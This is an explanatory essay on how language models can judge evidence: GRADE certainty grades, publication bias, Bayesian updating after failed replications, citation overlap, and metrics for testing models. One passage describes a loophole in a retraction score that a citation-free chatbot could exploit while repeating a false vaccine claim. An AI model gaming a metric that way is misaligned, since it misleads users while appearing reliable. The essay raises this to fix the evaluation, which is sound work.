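Reviewers can also raise the grade of well-conducted studies that aren't randomized. They consider raising the grade by one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. For example, putting babies to sleep on their fronts is associated with about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies raising the grade by one level. Smokers get lung cancer more than ten times as often as people who have never smoked, so that evidence can rise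 two levels, from low to high.

Reviewers may also raise the grade if larger doses have larger effects, although this is riskier. Studies once found that people who drank more coffee got pancreatic cancer more often, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

Publication bias is the hardest of the five for a language model to detect, because the missing studies aren't there to read. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone who read every published trial would have seen 48 positive results out of 51, or 94%, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. A model that summarized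 those 51 papers accurately would still greatly overstate how often the trials favored the drugs.

GRADE is worth copying only if its grades predict which results will hold up. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) compared old and updated versions of 150 Cochrane reviews. When certainty in the old version was high, the result kept its direction and statistical significance in 27 of 29 cases (93%), compared with 76% for moderate, 65% for low and 75% for very low certainty.

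The top grade therefore seems to indicate greater reliability, but the other three are hard to tell apart. Even the 93% figure overstates reliability a little, because an updated analysis keeps the old trials, so the result from a large body of evidence can't change much whether or not it is right. A model that reported "moderate" and "very low" certainty as very different levels of reliability would go beyond what this study supports.

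### What a failed replication should do to a belief

Unlike GRADE, Bayes' rule produces a probability. Suppose half of all findings of some kind are real, and researchers retest 200 of them, 100 real and 100 not. Their replications have 90% power, meaning they detect a real effect 90% of the time, and a 5% false-positive rate.

The replications miss 10 of the 100 real effects and correctly find nothing for 95 of the others. Of the 105 findings that fail to replicate, 10 are real, so a failed finding still has about a 10% chance of being real. If the replications had only 40% power, they would miss 60 real effects, and the chance would be 60/155, or 39%.

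In general, if *p* is the chance that the finding was real before the replication and *w* is the power,

chance after a failure = *p*(1 − *w*) / [*p*(1 − *w*) + 0.95(1 − *p*)].

| Chance before the failure | After a failure with 90% power | With 65% power | With 40% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 27% | 39% |
| 95% | 67% | 88% | 92% |

The bottom row shows why one failed replication shouldn't overturn a well-established result. If a good laboratory failed to find the Stroop effect, the most likely explanation would be bad luck or a mistake. The right-hand column shows how little evidence a low-powered replication provides. It would take about five failures at 40% power to count as much as one at 90%.

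A replication's power also depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. The replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* had a median power of 99.6% to detect the effect originally reported. If the odds were even beforehand, a failure at that power leaves less than a 1% chance that an effect of that size exists. But a replication of median size had only about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10, so a failure leaves a 27% chance of an effect that small. Because the same failure is very strong evidence against the original estimate but only moderate evidence against a weaker version of the claim, a good summary would say which of the two it means.

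Supporters of a finding often object that a failed replication was flawed, and sometimes they're right. To include this in the calculation, suppose there is a 20% chance that the replication's task couldn't have shown the effect even if it were real. The replication's actual power then falls from 90% to 73%, and the chance that the finding is real rises from 10% to 22%, which is still below even odds. The objection is weaker when several teams fail to replicate the finding using different tasks, as happened with ego depletion.

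If an effect has a 50% chance of being real, a successful replication at 90% power would raise that to about 95%, assuming the replication would have been published whatever it found. But the replication would show only that the effect appears again. It could repeat a flaw in the original design and lead to the same wrong interpretation.

Retractions need different treatment, because many have nothing to do with whether the claim is true. A sensible rule is to remove the support the paper gave and judge the claim on the remaining evidence. For the TIGIT paper, this means judging the claim as if those experiments had never been reported. For Wansink's soy paper, retracted because it overlapped with an earlier article, it means counting the result once instead of twice. A retraction for fabrication is also a reason to check the author's other work, though not to assume it is false.

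### A hundred papers, one experiment

Suppose a model reads Baumeister's 1998 experiment and 100 later papers that cite it in support of ego depletion. If none of the later papers reports new data, the model has read about only one experiment. Those papers would probably have cited it in the same way whether or not the effect was real, so the citations don't help determine whether it is.

Counting citations as evidence leads to absurd results, even if each one counts for very little. Suppose each citation raises the odds in favor of a claim by 10%. A hundred of them multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A claim that started at even odds would end up more than 99.99% certain, even though no one had done another experiment.

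Most real cases are less clear-cut, because studies partly overlap in their data, methods or authors. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent studies as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

where *n* is the number of studies and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred studies are worth about two. Nobody knows the correlation exactly for a real literature, but the formula shows how quickly overlap makes extra papers redundant.

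Reviews can also overlap. Kristensen and colleagues and Chinnatambi and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about beta-blockers and normal hearts. Both teams pooled the same trials, though Chinnatambi's team counted two jointly published trials as one. The second analysis therefore mostly confirms the arithmetic of the first, but a model might report that two independent analyses agree.

AI systems that cite one another's output as confirmation would create the same problem, which *Dead Science Walking* calls replication laundering. A model could guard against it by tracing each claim to the data and counting datasets instead of documents.

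There is some evidence that models can allow for overlap if they see the earlier findings. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, studied AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for results that surprise a language model. The system had asked for the model's expectations each time without showing it the earlier results. Experts judged that those results were informative about 13 of 44 "surprising" findings in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. When the researchers showed GPT-5-mini the 25 most similar earlier results, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Showing it all the earlier results worked slightly less well.

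### Rewriting an overconfident sentence

A model asked about self-control might write: "Research shows that using willpower on one task leaves people with less of it for the next." This describes the 1998 paper fairly and the current evidence badly. A better version is:

> Using self-control on one task probably has little or no effect on self-control in the next. Three large replications, published in 2016 and 2021, found average effects of 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 in a 2010 analysis of earlier studies.

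The new sentence gives the claim, the best current estimate, what happened when others retested it, and the dates. It is nearly three times as long, but a reader who stops at the colon still gets the right answer. Most people would also need the numbers explained. An effect of 0.62 means that someone who had just used self-control would do worse than someone who hadn't about 67% of the time, compared with 53% for an effect of 0.10 and 50% for no effect.

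The sentence leaves out Baumeister's 2024 defense of the theory, which belongs in a longer answer, particularly for a psychology student. Someone who only wants to know whether to schedule hard tasks for the morning doesn't need it.

A summary should include a caveat only if it would change what the reader believes or does. If every sentence came with a confidence interval, a replication history and a search date, few people would finish the summary, and those who did might miss the one warning that mattered. For example, a summary that covers ego depletion should mention the failed replications, but a summary of research on smoking and lung cancer doesn't need to mention one retracted paper among dozens of good ones unless it cites that paper.

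GRADE's developers put much of this detail in a table. The table lists each outcome with its effect, its certainty and the reasons for the grade, according to the summary points reproduced in HIFA's post on the final *BMJ* papers about GRADE (2025). A chatbot could put a similar table below a short answer in plain words.

Human reviewers don't always get the wording right either. *Beyond statistical significance* (2023) examined how Cochrane authors described results that weren't statistically significant. In about 27% of cases, they said one treatment was better or more harmful without acknowledging the uncertainty. A model trained to imitate Cochrane's prose would pick up some of this overconfidence.

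### How to tell whether a model does it well

The retraction score from *Dead Science Walking*, which penalizes citing retracted papers as support without a warning, barely distinguishes good systems from bad ones on ordinary questions. If about one citation in 500 is to a retracted paper, a system that never checks for retractions scores

1 − 1/500 = 0.998.

A perfect system scores 1. Checking every paper rather than none changes the score by only 0.002, and a single answer with 20 citations would usually show no difference.

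The score also has a loophole, because an answer with no citations has no retracted ones and gets a perfect 1. A chatbot could repeat Wakefield's claim about vaccines and autism from memory, without citing anything, and get full marks. Reporting how often a system gives a warning when it relies on a retracted paper, whether or not it formally cites the paper, would close this loophole. The score is more informative on a contested subject, where the system that never checks would fall to 0.90 if one citation in ten were to a retracted paper.

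Researchers can ask a model how likely each claim in a set is to replicate and grade its answers with the Brier score. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, but that is the wrong baseline if most of the claims fail. If 30% of them replicate, always answering 30% scores a better 0.21 without any knowledge of the individual claims.

That person would also be perfectly calibrated. A useful forecaster needs calibration but must also give higher probabilities to the claims that hold up. A fair test would therefore compare the model with the constant answer that fits the set best. It should also separate claims whose replications came out before the model's knowledge cutoff from those whose replications came out later, since the first group mostly tests memory and the second tests judgment. Asking the model to estimate the size of each effect would show whether it allows for exaggeration, which affects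 even findings that replicate.

Paired questions could test whether a model gives the right impression in an ordinary answer, which neither measure shows. Each pair would cover one finding that has held up and one that has failed, matched for field and fame. The model would get credit only if it endorsed the first and doubted the second.

| How the model behaves | Endorses the sound finding | Doubts the failed finding | Gets both right |
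|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubts everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Has some skill | 70% | 80% | 56% |

The last two rows assume that the two answers are independent.

The pairs should also vary in age. Stroop published his effect in 1935 and Baumeister's paper came out in 1998, so a model that preferred newer research would get that pair wrong. In other pairs, the newer finding should be the sound one. Stroop's and Baumeister's effects are so famous that a leading model would probably handle them correctly, so most of the test should use obscure findings.

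A summary should treat findings that nobody has retested as a separate category, because neither endorsing nor doubting them is quite right. A good summary would mention that the evidence comes from a single study and give a rough probability that the finding is correct.

### Should a model defer to reviews?

In medicine, a model should normally start from the latest good systematic review. The reviewers had the full papers and months to read them, and they followed a method that others can check. Models given the same studies have often failed to reach the reviewers' conclusions, especially when the evidence was weak. Relying on the review also gives the user a named source whose conclusions they can dispute.

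But experts can be wrong or slow. Pediatricians' old advice about peanuts was wrong, and it was official policy. In *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, Jernberg (2026) complains that an American guideline left its recommendation unchanged in 2025, even though it acknowledged a large trial, presented in 2024, that found no benefit from beta-blockers in patients with normal heart function.

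The delay had some justification. The trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 25% or more, and a later pair of trials found a benefit, though in a group that included patients with slightly weakened hearts. The pooled analysis in November 2025 resolved the question. A model that had reversed the advice after the first trial would have been right partly by luck.

A summary can't always settle a question by deferring to guidelines or reviews. The American guidelines strongly recommended beta-blockers for all patients after a heart attack, but the European guidelines gave a weaker recommendation for patients whose heart function wasn't reduced. Reviews also have faults, and *Yet another problem with systematic reviews* (Uttley, Weng and Falzon, 2024) is a running catalogue of them. In much of psychology, economics and education, there may be no recent review to defer to.

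The best compromise is probably for the model to report the review's conclusion and search date first, then look for later studies large enough to change it. If the model disagrees with the review, it should say so separately and explain why, so that readers can tell its judgment from the experts'. It should need a stronger reason to depart from a high-certainty conclusion than from one the reviewers considered shaky, since few high-certainty conclusions have changed when reviews were updated.

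A model needs little judgment to depart from a review when it notices that a journal has retracted one of the review's trials, or that a new trial is larger than all the old ones combined. Models have so far been weakest at departures that take more judgment, such as deciding that the reviewers were too lenient about missing data.

Researchers could measure whether these departures help. They could give a model an old review and the trials published since, withhold the updated review, and then compare the model's conclusion with the update's. Half the reviews in the test would need to be ones whose conclusions changed, because otherwise a model could score well by always repeating the old conclusion. In Bashir's sample, such a model would have agreed with 196 of the 204 updates and missed all eight changes.
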